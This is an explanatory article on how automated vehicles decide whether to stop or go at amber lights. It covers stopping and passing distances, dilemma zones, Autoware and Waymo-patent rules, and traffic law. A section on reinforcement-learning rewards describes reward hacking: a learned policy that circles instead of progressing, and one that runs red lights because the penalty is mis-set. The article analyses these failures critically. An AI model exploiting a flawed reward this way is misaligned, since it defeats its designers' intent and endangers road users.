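# Stopping or going at an amber light: how automated vehicles decide and how learned driving policies are rewarded

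## Amber lights, braking and learned driving policies: the background

A driverless car is approaching traffic lights at 54 km/h (15 metres per second). The signal changes from green to amber when the car is 45 metres from the stop line. Amber lasts 3 seconds at this junction, so at a steady speed the car would reach the line just as the light turns red. A human driver is following close behind.

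At an amber light, the car can brake for the line or drive on, and either choice can be a mistake. If it crosses the line after the signal has turned red (a red-light entry), it may meet side-road traffic that has just got a green light, and a crash there is likely to be side-on. If it brakes hard, the driver behind may react too late and hit it from behind. Braking and then deciding to drive on can create both dangers, because the car has lost the speed it needed to clear the junction and has already surprised the driver behind.

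*Experiments in the Dilemma Zone*, an Association for Psychological Science article on research into driver behaviour, describes stopping or going at an amber light as a quick decision that people make without much information. An automated vehicle has better information in some respects, since it measures its own speed precisely and can look up the stop line on a stored map, but it still needs a procedure to turn that information into a choice. Engineers can write the procedure by hand or produce it by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

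### The signal cycle and what amber is for

Traffic signals make streams of traffic whose paths cross take turns using a junction. Each stream gets green, then amber, then red while the others go, and the sequence repeats. British signals also show red and amber together for 2 seconds before green, but the choice between stopping and going arises only at the steady amber after green.

*Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US Department of Transportation, describes the amber light as a warning to drivers that the right of way is about to pass to a conflicting stream of traffic. Its length is a compromise between giving drivers enough time to stop or get through and using up time in which traffic could be flowing. US guidance recommends 3 to 6 seconds, with the longer values for faster roads, while Britain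 uses 3 seconds everywhere.

In many places, an all-red interval follows amber, during which every conflicting stream faces red. This gives a vehicle that crossed the line at the end of amber some time to clear the junction before cross traffic starts. A car that enters a fraction of a second late may also find the junction empty, but it has still entered on red. Drivers' legal duties during amber vary from place to place.

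Amber onset, the moment when a signal changes from green to amber, is often hard to predict. The US Federal Highway Administration distinguishes pre-timed signals, which run on a fixed cycle, from actuated signals, which lengthen or shorten the green according to the traffic they detect. A vehicle cannot use a timetable to predict when an actuated signal will change, so it has to approach every green light prepared for amber to appear at any moment.

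### Speed, braking and jerk

At 15 metres per second, a car covers three or four times its own length every second. Deceleration is the rate at which it loses speed. At 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), it slows by 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h, every second. That is a firm but ordinary stop, close to the 10 feet per second squared that Cesme and colleagues describe in their review as the usual US assumption for timing amber lights. An emergency stop on dry tarmac can reach about 8 m/s².

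A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at a constant 3 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 37.5 metres to stop. If the amber lasts 3 seconds, a car that stops properly will therefore still be moving when the light turns red. The car in the example has 45 metres in which to stop, so it can travel 7.5 metres, which takes half a second, before its brakes must start to slow it.

A human driver would probably use up more than that. Traffic engineers typically allow 1 second for a driver to notice the amber and start braking, during which the car travels 15 metres. The driver would then have to brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop at the line, 30 metres ahead.

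The driver behind also needs time to react after the brake lights ahead come on. After one second, the gap between the cars is closing at 11 km/h if the front car brakes at 3 m/s², and at 29 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s².

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. If a car builds up to 3 m/s² of braking over one second, the jerk is 3 m/s³. If it gets there in a fifth of a second, the jerk is 15 m/s³, and passengers feel a lurch even though the final braking is no harder. They feel a similar lurch at the end of a stop if the driver holds the pedal down until the wheels stop turning. Deceleration and jerk affect comfort separately, so a controller that handles one well can still handle the other badly.

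### From camera image to brakes

Most descriptions of automated driving divide the work into stages. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list perception, localization, planning and control. At a traffic light, perception finds the signal in the camera image and classifies its colour. Localization works out where the car is on its map, and so how far it is from the stop line. Planning decides whether to stop or go and sets a target speed for each moment ahead. Control turns these speeds into commands to the brakes or the motor.

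An error in an early stage carries through to later ones, so even a sound decision rule will produce a bad decision if the camera software mistakes amber for green. Autoware's *Traffic Light*, the documentation for one module of an open-source driving system, acknowledges that the module depends on accurate perception and describes how it handles some difficult cases. If the software has never detected a signal marked on the map, it treats that signal as permission to pass. If it detected the signal earlier but has since lost track of it, it plans to stop.

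Each stage also takes time. The camera has to capture an image and the software has to classify it. Autoware then deliberately waits until a stop signal has persisted for a set time before acting on it, so that the plan does not change every time the classification flickers. ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, lists two more delays among the planner's settings: the time until the software issues a control command and the time the vehicle takes to respond to it.

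Suppose that image processing takes 0.1 seconds, confirmation 0.2, planning 0.1 and the brakes 0.2. The total of 0.6 seconds is well under the human allowance, but the car has covered 9 metres and missed its half-second limit. It now has to brake slightly harder than 3 m/s². If 3 m/s² is its chosen braking limit, the car is on the edge of what engineers call the dilemma zone, where a vehicle can neither stop within that limit nor cross the line before red.

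A camera shows that the light is amber but not how long it will stay amber. Some signals transmit the remaining time, and Autoware can use that information. Otherwise, Autoware relies on a stored amber duration. At 15 metres per second, a one-second error in that duration makes the estimate of how far the car can travel before red wrong by 15 metres.

Some developers replace the separate stages with a single neural network (a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights) that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. This is called end-to-end driving. A network can also replace just one part of the staged design. It might only choose between stopping and going, or it might calculate an acceleration from speed, distance and signal colour.

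### Rules, imitation and reinforcement learning

Autoware's traffic-light module is an example of a hand-written rule. Below a set speed, the car always stops for amber. Above that speed, it stops if it can do so before the line within its limits on deceleration and jerk. If it cannot, the software checks whether the car will cross during amber. An engineer can read such a rule and work out what the car will do at any speed and distance. But the rule covers only what its programmers put into it. The documentation lists quick decisions that depend on traffic conditions as future work, and no step in the published procedure refers to a driver close behind.

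Imitation learning uses examples instead of a rule. Developers record human drivers approaching traffic lights, then adjust a network until its output in each recorded situation matches what the human did. Developers do not have to define good driving, but the network copies the drivers' habits as well as their skill. If the recorded drivers often go through the light at the last moment, the network will tend to do the same.

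A less obvious difficulty arises where drivers disagree. Suppose that at 45 metres from the line, half of them brake at 3 m/s² and half keep a steady speed. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will learn to output the average, a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². A car braking at that rate would cross the line at 34 km/h, about 0.7 seconds after the light turned red, which is worse than anything the recorded drivers did. Some other training methods represent the two choices separately.

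Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic setup of reinforcement learning as an agent interacting with an environment. The method doesn't need a written rule or recorded examples. At an amber light, the agent is the program that controls the car's speed. The environment, usually simulated, is everything else: the road, the signal, the car's own mechanics and the other vehicles.

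The state describes the simulation at one moment, including the car's speed, its distance from the line, the colour of the signal, the remaining amber time and the position of the car behind. The agent chooses an action, for instance an acceleration of −3 m/s². The simulator then advances by a short step, here a tenth of a second, after which the car is travelling at 14.7 metres per second and is 43.5 metres from the line. The simulator also returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. An episode is one run, from the approach until the car has cleared the junction or crashed.

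The policy is the function that maps what the vehicle observes to an acceleration. It is usually a neural network. Its weights are more or less random at the start of training, so the simulated car may stop far short of the line or drive straight through a red light. Over many episodes, the training algorithm estimates which actions lead to higher total reward and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. Early training should take place in a simulator because the program has to make errors to learn how much they reduce its reward.

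Murphy also separates the state of the world from the observation the agent receives. If the observation includes the signal's colour but neither the remaining amber time nor the time since amber onset, a policy with no memory of earlier observations cannot distinguish the first tenth of a second of amber from the last. At a given speed and distance, it must respond the same way to both, however long it is trained.

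### Why the reward decides what the policy learns

Training aims to increase the sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over the many ways an episode can unfold. Most driving work uses a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a reward 3 seconds away counts for 74% of its full value and one 30 seconds away for 5%. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that the undiscounted sum of rewards is generally considered the correct measure for tasks with a definite end. Researchers discount anyway because it helps them train deep networks.

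Training optimises a driving policy only for its reward, so the policy may disregard anything the designer wants but leaves out of that reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers' experience. The resulting policy may accelerate hard and with high jerk, because the reward doesn't penalise a rough ride. At an amber light, the same omission would let a car wait until the last moment to brake and then stop as violently as the tyres allow.

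Rewards can also contain loopholes. In a well-known kind of failure, a program that earns points for moving forward learns to drive in circles and never reaches its goal. Researchers often call this "reward hacking", a term that Knox and colleagues say unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed measure.

A badly chosen number in the reward can create a loophole at a traffic light. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 point for every second of delay and 20 points for entering on red, and stopping at a junction means a 30-second delay. Without discounting, stopping loses 30 points and driving through on red loses 20. Successful training will produce a car that runs the light, although the designer presumably added the penalty to prevent that. A 40-point penalty would fix this case but fail at a junction where the wait is 45 seconds.

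The discount factor can also reverse the result. With γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, and with the delay counted from amber onset, the 30-second wait reduces the discounted return by only about 9.5 points, because most of the wait lies far in the future. The 20-point penalty, 3 seconds away, still reduces it by nearly 15. Stopping is now the better choice for a car that would have run the red light, even though the designer has changed only the discount factor, which researchers usually choose to make training easier.

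## When a vehicle can stop, can pass, can do both or can do neither

A penalty for entering on red can't teach a policy to stop where the car is unable to. When the light turns amber, a car may be too close to the stop line to stop and, at some of those distances, also too far away to cross it before red. For a given speed, two distances from the line determine whether the car can stop, cross before red, do both or do neither.

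### Stopping distance and passing distance

Stopping distance has two parts. For a reaction time τ (tau), the vehicle carries on at its original speed v and covers vτ. In an automated car, τ is the total delay from camera to brakes. The vehicle then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/a, or v²/2a:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/2a

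Passing distance is simpler. If amber lasts Y seconds, a vehicle that holds its speed covers vY before red:

passing distance = vY

When the light turns amber, a car can stop if it is farther from the line than its stopping distance, and it can get across if it is closer than its passing distance. If the stopping distance is shorter than the passing distance, a car between the two can do either and is in the option zone. If the stopping distance is longer, a car between the two can do neither and is in the dilemma zone. On a given approach, a vehicle at a given speed can face at most one of these zones.

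A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a signal with a 3-second amber has a passing distance of 45 metres. A human driver with a 1-second reaction time and a braking limit of 3 m/s² needs 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 metres to stop, so the dilemma zone is 7.5 metres long. A driver who is 50 metres away at amber onset and brakes at 3 m/s² will stop 2.5 metres past the line. If the driver holds a steady speed instead, the car will cross the line a third of a second after the signal turns red.

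With a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car's stopping distance falls to 42 metres, and the dilemma zone becomes an option zone 3 metres long. The margin is thin, because the car covers 3 metres in a fifth of a second. With the 0.6-second delay of the earlier example, the car would instead have a dilemma zone of 1.5 metres.

Rain has a larger effect. Suppose the developers lower the braking limit to 2 m/s² on a wet road, to stay well clear of a skid. Even with the fast computer, the stopping distance rises to 60.75 metres, and the dilemma zone returns. It is now 15.75 metres long, twice as long as the human driver's on a dry road. The signal and the speed are the same in all three cases, so a map of dilemma zones would also have to specify the vehicle, its braking limit and the weather.

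### The amber length that removes the dilemma

Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), three researchers at General Motors, gave the standard treatment of the problem in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*. They asked whether a motorist who keeps to the speed limit can end up too close to the junction to stop comfortably and too far away to get through. They wrote one equation for stopping and one for getting through, and found that the answer depends on the length of the amber relative to the car's speed.

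The dilemma zone vanishes when the passing distance is at least as long as the stopping distance. Setting vY equal to vτ + v²/2a and dividing by v gives the shortest amber that achieves this:

Y = τ + v/2a

The human driver at 15 m/s needs an amber of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 seconds to avoid a dilemma zone, half a second longer than the signal in the example provides. Solving the same equation for speed gives v = 2a(Y − τ), the highest speed at which a car has no dilemma zone.

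| Vehicle and road | Stopping distance at 15 m/s | Zone with a 3 s amber | Shortest amber with no dilemma zone | Highest speed with no dilemma zone at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, dry (τ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s²) | 52.5 m | Dilemma, 7.5 m | 3.5 s | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |
| Automated, dry (τ = 0.3 s, a = 3 m/s²) | 42 m | Option, 3 m | 2.8 s | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Automated, wet (τ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s²) | 60.75 m | Dilemma, 15.75 m | 4.05 s | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |

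An automated vehicle can act on the figures in the last column. A traffic engineer has to lengthen the amber for everyone to remove the dilemma zone, but an automated car, given the amber length and its own braking limit, can avoid the zone by approaching a green light slowly enough. On the wet road it would have to slow from 54 to 39 km/h at every green signal, which would lengthen the trip and surprise the drivers behind.

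A fixed amber time works worst on fast roads. At 80 km/h, the human driver's stopping distance is about 105 metres and the 3-second passing distance is about 67 metres, leaving a 38-metre dilemma zone. The driver would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² to eliminate it.

Gazis and his colleagues compared the ambers at 15 approaches with their version of the formula, which requires the car to clear the far side of the junction before red, not just cross the line. They used reaction times of 1.14 seconds (the average they had observed) and 0.75 seconds, and braking at a third and at half of gravity (3.3 and 4.9 m/s²). They described the lower braking rate as fairly high and undesirable in normal driving, and the higher one as a very hard stop. Even with the shorter reaction time and the harder braking, 13 of the 15 ambers were too short. One of them, on a 25 mph street, had recently been lengthened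 from only about 2.1 seconds to 2.7.

The formula removes the dilemma only for drivers who react as quickly and brake as hard as it assumes. McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, checked the usual US values, a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared, against more than 320 hours of video from 83 approaches in five states. Drivers who were first in their lane to stop matched these values almost exactly on average, taking 1.00 second from amber onset to brake lights and decelerating at 10.08 feet per second squared (3.07 m/s²). But 15% of them took longer than 1.33 seconds, and 15% braked at less than 2.2 m/s².

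Their average deceleration is also weaker evidence about comfort than it looks, because drivers who stop from far away only need to brake gently. In the same data, drivers less than 4.5 seconds from the line averaged 3.4 m/s², and those farther away averaged 2.7 m/s². The overall average of 3 m/s² therefore depends partly on where the sampled cars were. It doesn't establish the hardest braking that drivers would accept, so it doesn't justify using 3 m/s² as a controller's limit.

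### Gradients, junction width and slow cars

Gravity helps a car stop uphill and works against it downhill. The usual US formula accounts for this by adjusting the braking rate. With G for gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and s for the slope, positive uphill and negative downhill, the amber length becomes

Y = τ + v/(2a + 2Gs)

On a 5% downhill slope, Gs is −0.49, so a braking limit of 3 m/s² on level road falls to 2.51 m/s². The automated car's stopping distance grows from 42 to 49.3 metres, enough to turn its option zone into a dilemma zone on a dry road. McGee and his colleagues cite a rule of thumb that adds a tenth of a second of amber for every 1% of slope, which is almost exactly right in this example.

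A controller that regulates deceleration directly could hold 3 m/s² downhill by braking harder, but passengers would notice the extra braking because the slope already tips them forwards. The formula keeps the braking effort constant instead, and human drivers seem to do roughly the same. In the video data, the average deceleration was 2.9 m/s² on steep downhill approaches, 3.1 on level ones and 3.7 on steep uphill ones, based on only 44, 93 and 127 cars respectively.

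The second addition is the time a car needs to get out of the way. If w is the distance from the stop line to the far side of the conflict area and L is the length of the car, the rear bumper clears the junction (w + L)/v seconds after the front bumper crosses the line. Gazis and colleagues put this into the amber itself:

Y = τ + v/2a + (w + L)/v

For a 5-metre car crossing a 15-metre junction at 15 m/s, the extra term is 1.33 seconds. If the amber has to cover all of this time, the human driver needs an amber of 4.83 seconds. With a 3-second amber, a car can clear the whole junction before red only if it is within 45 − 20 = 25 metres of the line when the amber begins. The fast-reacting automated car, which had an option zone when it only had to cross the line before red, now has a dilemma zone from 25 to 42 metres. Local law determines which of the two standards applies to a driver.

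US engineers now usually set the amber from the first two terms and the all-red interval from the third. McGee and his colleagues subtract a second from the all-red interval because cross traffic doesn't start instantly. In their measurements, the first driver in a waiting queue took about 1.1 seconds to start after the light turned green and about 4.1 seconds to reach the nearest point of conflict. The one-second allowance depends on how human drivers behave. An automated car waiting at the side road might pull away sooner, and a car that is already moving when it arrives as the light turns green has no start-up delay.

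The clearing term also means that, below a certain speed, a slower car needs a longer amber, because (w + L)/v grows by more than v/2a shrinks as speed falls. In this example that speed is 11 m/s. Suppose engineers set the amber to 4.83 seconds, the right value for cars at the 15 m/s limit, and a car approaches at 5 m/s. With a human driver it needs 9.2 metres to stop, but at a steady speed it can clear the junction only from within 4.2 metres. It therefore has a 5-metre dilemma zone, while a car at the limit has none.

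Two of the original researchers returned to this case 36 years later in *A review of the yellow interval dilemma* (Liu, Herman and Gazis, 1996). The paper showed that the 1960 formula removes the dilemma for cars at the speed limit, and that a slower driver inside a personal dilemma zone can still clear the junction, but only by accelerating towards the limit or beyond it. From the far edge of its zone, the crawling car would need a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s². A program that assumes constant speed would wrongly conclude that the car could not clear the junction. Liu and his colleagues also considered it redundant to divide the interval into an amber part and a red clearance part.

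The original model also leaves out turning traffic. According to SSTI's *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (2020), US states had generally relied on the 1960 solution, which covers cars moving at constant speed over flat ground. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body, then recommended an extended method, based on work by Mats Järlström, that allows for drivers slowing down to turn. An automated car likewise has to calculate its passing distance from the speeds it will actually drive. If it is about to slow from 15 to 7 m/s for a corner, it can't use vY, which assumes constant speed.

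A small error in these calculations can reverse the conclusion. The University of Idaho's *Signal Timing Design* includes a student exercise about a driver who was ticketed at 50 mph and wants to prove in court that the signal left a dilemma zone. The published solution gives a stopping distance of 434 feet and concludes that the driver needed 7 seconds to get through, while the signal allowed only 6. But it converts the speed to feet per second in a formula meant for miles per hour. With the error corrected, the stopping distance is about 240 feet and the time needed is 4.3 seconds, so the signal left no dilemma zone. The original answer would hold only if the driver would not brake harder than 2.3 m/s².

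### Where human drivers disagree

The zones so far are derived from mechanics. The indecision zone is instead based on drivers' behavior. It is the stretch of road where some drivers stop for the light and others in the same position keep going. By convention, it runs from the point where 10% of drivers stop to the point where 90% do.

The literature often uses "dilemma zone" for both the mechanical and the behavioural idea. Some engineers call the mechanical one a Type I dilemma zone and the behavioural one Type II, while others call the behavioural one an "option zone". *Characterize Dynamic Dilemma Zone and Minimize its Effect at Signalized Intersections* (Wei, 2008) clarifies the terms and keeps all three zones separate. A long enough amber removes the mechanical dilemma zone, but drivers will still disagree about whether to stop. They may not know which zone they are in, since they can't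 see the point beyond which they can no longer stop at 3 m/s².

Since the early 1960s, researchers have measured how drivers differ in whether they stop at an amber light. *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals* (1961) used observations at five junctions in three speed zones to estimate the probability of stopping at each distance from the junction. The results did not support the popular idea that drivers treat a long amber as extra green time.

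McGee and colleagues used a much larger sample of 7,482 cars, which they grouped by travel time, the number of seconds each car would have taken to reach the line at its approach speed. The table below gives the share of each group that stopped. The distances and braking rates are calculated for a car travelling at 15 m/s with a 1-second reaction time.

| Travel time to the line | Distance at 15 m/s | Braking needed to stop | Share of drivers who stopped |
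|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 30 m | 7.5 m/s² | 4.7% |
| 2.5 s | 37.5 m | 5.0 m/s² | 7.9% |
| 3.0 s | 45 m | 3.8 m/s² | 17.7% |
| 3.5 s | 52.5 m | 3.0 m/s² | 37.6% |
| 4.0 s | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | 56.4% |
| 4.5 s | 67.5 m | 2.1 m/s² | 73.8% |
| 5.0 s | 75 m | 1.9 m/s² | 86.9% |
| 5.5 s | 82.5 m | 1.7 m/s² | 93.1% |

In a curve fitted to the data, 10% of drivers stop when they are about 2.5 seconds away and 90% when they are about 5.2 seconds away. These times hardly change between 25 and 55 mph. At 15 m/s, the indecision zone therefore runs from roughly 37 to 78 metres. The human driver's dilemma zone, from 45 to 52.5 metres, covers less than a fifth of that range. At 52.5 metres, the nearest point from which that driver can stop at 3 m/s², more than 60% of people drove on.

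However, most of the American drivers had more than 3 seconds of amber. About three-quarters of the first cars to stop were at signals with ambers over 4 seconds, where a driver 4 seconds from the line could often expect to cross in time. The percentages may therefore not apply to a junction with a 3-second amber. The 1961 finding suggests that drivers adapt less to amber length than one might think, but it comes from only five junctions.

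The zone also varies with the drivers sampled. In *Characterizing Driver Behavior on Signalized Intersection Approaches*, all drivers stopped if the light changed when they were 5.5 seconds from the junction, and 9% stopped if it changed when they were 1.6 seconds away. For drivers under 40, the zone ran from 1.85 to 3.9 seconds, much closer to the junction than in the five-state data. Drivers aged 65 and over were significantly less likely than younger drivers to go through if the light changed when they were close to the junction.

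An automated car running a fixed rule doesn't have an indecision zone in this sense, because it would do the same thing each time from the same position. However, the driver behind it may be human and used to how other people drive. At 42 to 45 metres, which is in the automated car's option zone on a dry road, fewer than one in five of the observed drivers stopped. If the automated car always stops there, the driver behind may not expect it, which may raise the risk of a rear-end crash.

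### What driving software does in each zone

When a car can either stop or pass but not both, the decision is easy. Programs differ when the car can do both or neither, and much of the difference depends on which distance each program tests.

The simplest design depends only on how hard the car would have to brake, not on how long the amber lasts. Foretellix's *Junction Behavior* describes a simulated driver for use as traffic in virtual road tests. It stops at amber only if the deceleration needed is below a threshold, by default between 2 and 3 m/s², and otherwise goes ahead. A car in the option zone therefore stops, and a car in the dilemma zone enters on red. Because the threshold varies, cars in the same position can act differently, as human drivers do. For example, a car 50 metres from the line at 15 m/s needs 2.25 m/s² to stop, assuming no reaction delay. With a threshold of 3 m/s²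 it stops, and with a threshold of 2 m/s² it crosses the line a third of a second after a three-second amber ends.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes the same test in a patent application. *Traffic Signal Response For Autonomous Vehicles* (Gutmann, Wendel and colleagues, 2018) calculates the braking needed to stop as v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is its distance to the junction, and lets the car continue if that exceeds a comfortable limit. The application lists three cases in which the result can be poor. A car that is already braking might need to brake only slightly harder to stop. A car that is accelerating would have to switch abruptly to hard braking. The light may also turn red well before the car arrives, which is the dilemma zone.

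They propose testing the passing distance instead. The computer estimates when the light will turn red, predicts the car's speed until then, and calculates where the car will be. The speed prediction can account for slower cars ahead and bends in the road, so it need not assume a constant speed. The car goes if a chosen point on it, such as the rear bumper, will be at least a threshold distance (for example, 5 metres) inside the junction; otherwise it stops. The threshold shrinks as the car gets closer to the junction. A patent application describes a design, so Waymo's cars may not behave this way.

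The 5-metre margin is a sensible precaution against small prediction errors, but even measured from the front bumper, it cuts the passing distance in the example from 45 to 40 metres. The stopping distance is still 42 metres, so the dry-road option zone becomes a dilemma zone 2 metres long. If the margin is measured from the rear bumper of a 5-metre car, the passing distance falls to 35 metres and the dilemma zone grows to 7 metres. A larger margin makes it more certain that the car will get through, but it also leaves more positions from which the car has to brake hard.

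Autoware uses both distances. Its documentation draws a curve for the distance needed to stop within limits on deceleration and jerk, and a line for the distance the car covers during amber. The two designs above differ from it in opposite ways:

| Design | Car can stop and can pass | Car can do neither |
|---|---|---|
| Braking test alone (Foretellix, and the first test in Gutmann and colleagues) | Stops | Goes, and enters on red |
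| Predicted position at red (second test in Gutmann and colleagues) | Goes | Stops, braking above the comfortable limit |
| Autoware | Stops | Stops, braking beyond its normal limits |

Autoware's documentation calls stopping in the option zone "the safety choice". A good argument for this is that, when both stopping and passing seem possible, stopping relies on fewer assumptions. Stopping distance depends on the car's own speed, reaction time and brakes, but not on the length of the amber. Passing distance depends on the assumed amber length, which may be wrong, and on the road ahead staying clear.

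The argument is weaker where ambers are long. With a 5-second amber, the passing distance at 15 m/s is 75 metres, so the option zone runs from 42 to 75 metres. Autoware would stop a car 45 metres away, even though the car could cross the line with 2 seconds of amber left. In the US data, most drivers in that position kept going. Stopping there rules out a red-light entry that was already unlikely, and the rule doesn't take the car behind into account.

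In the dilemma zone, Autoware relaxes its limits on deceleration and jerk to comply with traffic regulations, which its documentation calls an emergency stop. A car just beyond the passing distance has to brake hardest, and needs a deceleration of v/(2(Y − τ)) to stop at the line. With an amber time Y of 3 seconds and a reaction time τ of 0.3 seconds, this is 2.8 m/s² at a speed v of 15 m/s, 3.7 at 20 m/s and 4.6 at 25 m/s. These are firm stops, but on a dry road they are well within the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres can provide. The stop would be unnecessarily harsh if the controller braked as hard as possible when it only needed to exceed its normal limit slightly.

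On ice, the rule can make matters worse. Suppose the tyres can provide only 1 m/s² of braking and the car is 50 metres from the line at 15 m/s. If it holds its speed, it crosses the line a third of a second after red. If it brakes as hard as it can, it crosses 0.7 seconds after red at 42 km/h, and then takes longer to clear the junction. Relaxing a comfort limit helps only if there is spare grip, so a better rule would have the car first check whether it can physically stop.

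The jerk limit also affects the boundaries, because the formula for stopping distance assumes that braking reaches its full rate at once. If the car instead builds up to 3 m/s² over one second, its stopping distance grows by 7.4 metres to 49.4, and the 3-metre option zone becomes a dilemma zone of 4.4 metres. If it builds up over a fifth of a second, the stopping distance grows by only 1.5 metres and half of the option zone remains. Autoware also lets developers set a margin to stop the car short of the line. That margin and the wait that guards against flickering detections both increase the distance the car needs to stop.

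The rule that a slow car always stops at amber is easier to defend. At 2 m/s, with the same 0.3-second reaction time and 3 m/s² of braking, a car can stop within 1.3 metres, but its full length would take 10 seconds to clear a 15-metre junction. The rule works less well for a car creeping forward in a queue with its front bumper half a metre from the line. That car can't stop before the line within the normal braking limit, but the speed rule skips the test that would have detected this. It may stop with its nose over the line, which is a minor fault unless there is a pedestrian crossing just beyond.

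A later copy of Autoware's documentation adds an optional exception for turning lanes. If the map shows that the signal has an arrow light and the signal has gone from green to amber, the car passes even where it would normally stop or make an emergency stop. The stated purpose is to avoid sudden braking. In the dilemma zone, though, a car that passes will, by its own calculation, cross on red unless it speeds up. The exception also removes the stopping rule where stopping tends to be easier, because the car may already have slowed for the turn. It may suit junctions where the arrow comes on immediately after the amber, but the listed conditions don't require the signal to work that way.

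A second open-source program takes a different approach when the car can't get through at its present speed. LunaticAI's *Source code for agents.rules.obstacles.traffic_light_rules* is part of a driver for CARLA, a driving simulator, so it controls no real vehicle. By default it treats amber as a hazard. A developer can switch on an option to try to pass, and the car then aims for 1.33 times the speed limit, or for its existing target speed if that is higher. With a 15 m/s limit, an instant response and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the passing distance rises from 45 to about 54 metres. That covers the whole human driver's dilemma zone, but the car enters the junction at 72 km/h where the limit is 54 km/h.

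In 1960, Gazis and colleagues had already considered the option of speeding up to clear the junction. They treated it as part of the problem, since a signal that forces a motorist to choose between speeding and running a red light is badly timed. They also pointed out that cars accelerate less well at high speed. A good car of the day could manage only about 0.08 g, or 0.8 m/s², at 65 mph. An electric car can accelerate much faster, but speeding up still makes it harder to stop if the light changes earlier than expected, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A car needs 42 metres to stop from 15 m/s and 73 metres from 20 m/s.

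There is little direct evidence on which of these designs works best in traffic. In *Extending the decision-making process during yellow phase*, Papadopoulos, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2024) simulated automated vehicles at amber lights with safety in mind. They noted that researchers had studied stop-or-go decisions exhaustively for human drivers but not yet thoroughly for automated vehicles.

### When the signal sends the remaining time

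Every rule that uses passing distance depends on the time left before the light turns red. A car with only a camera has to estimate this by subtracting the time since amber onset from an assumed amber length. In the design by Gutmann and colleagues, the assumed length can be a fixed default, a measured value for that signal or an estimate from the speed limit. None of these is enough if the car didn't detect the change to amber. If it comes round a bend or out from behind a lorry and the light is already amber, it can't determine whether 3 seconds or a tenth of a second remains.

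Autoware has an optional setting for signals that transmit the remaining time. It includes a safety margin, the minimum time before red at which the car may still pass. With R seconds remaining and a margin of m, the passing distance becomes v(R − m). At 15 m/s with 3 seconds left, a margin of 0.2 seconds shortens this distance from 45 to 42 metres, which eliminates the option zone in the example. Below a set speed, the car instead goes only if enough time remains for it to pull away. This prevents a nearly stationary car from setting off into a junction when the signal is about to change.

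The message could help more if it arrived before amber. Suppose the signal announces the change 1 second ahead. A car with a 0.3-second delay can then start braking 0.7 seconds before amber onset. Measured from its position at amber onset, its stopping distance falls from 42 metres to 27 on the dry road. On the wet road it falls from 60.75 to 45.75, which almost eliminates the dilemma zone. A pre-timed signal can easily give this notice. An actuated signal can do so only if its controller fixes the time of the change a second early, which reduces its flexibility by that much.

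A transmitted time can also be wrong or missing, so a car needs a fallback. Gutmann and his colleagues provide one for a light that turns red earlier than expected. The car goes back to the braking test to check whether it can still stop no more than a short distance into the junction, for example about a metre.

Cars can also send information to the signal. USA TODAY's *Yellow lights are inconsistent and chaotic. Here's why* describes a trial in Indiana by Jijo Mathew and Howell Li, who worked together at Purdue University. Devices sent the traffic signals the exact position of an approaching car. The signal can then hold green briefly while a car is in the dilemma zone, or change early while the zone is empty. The researchers found that the technology could reduce red-light running. The car would avoid the hardest decision, but only at junctions with the equipment, so a controller for ordinary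 roads still needs a rule for when the car can neither stop nor pass.

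## What traffic law requires at amber

When a car can either stop or cross before the light turns red, Autoware's software stops the car, while one design in Waymo's patent application has it drive on. But in many places the law requires the car to stop.

### Permissive and restrictive rules

A permissive rule lets a vehicle enter the junction at any time before the light turns red. Under California's Vehicle Code, which is permissive, a steady yellow light warns drivers that the green is ending or that red is about to follow, but doesn't require them to stop. The motoring guide *Is Running a Yellow Light Against the Law?* describes entering on amber as legal in many places.

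A restrictive rule requires a vehicle to stop at amber unless it cannot do so safely. New Jersey, for example, exempts a vehicle too close to the junction to stop safely even with suitable brakes.

The main international treaty on traffic signals, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, sets a restrictive rule for amber. Under Article 23, as reproduced in the Estonian gazette Riigi Teataja, vehicles may not pass the stop line at amber unless they cannot stop safely when the light appears.

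*Provisions applying to signs in Parts 2 and 3*, part of Britain's 2016 traffic sign regulations, gives amber the same prohibition as red, except for a vehicle "so close to the stop line that it cannot safely be stopped" before crossing it. For that vehicle, amber means the same as the green signal before it. Hong Kong has nearly the same rule, but specifies that the exception depends on how close the vehicle was "when the light signal first appears", according to CLIC's legal information page *stop crossing stop line*. A driver who could have stopped when amber appeared, but hesitated until it was too late, therefore can't rely on the exception.

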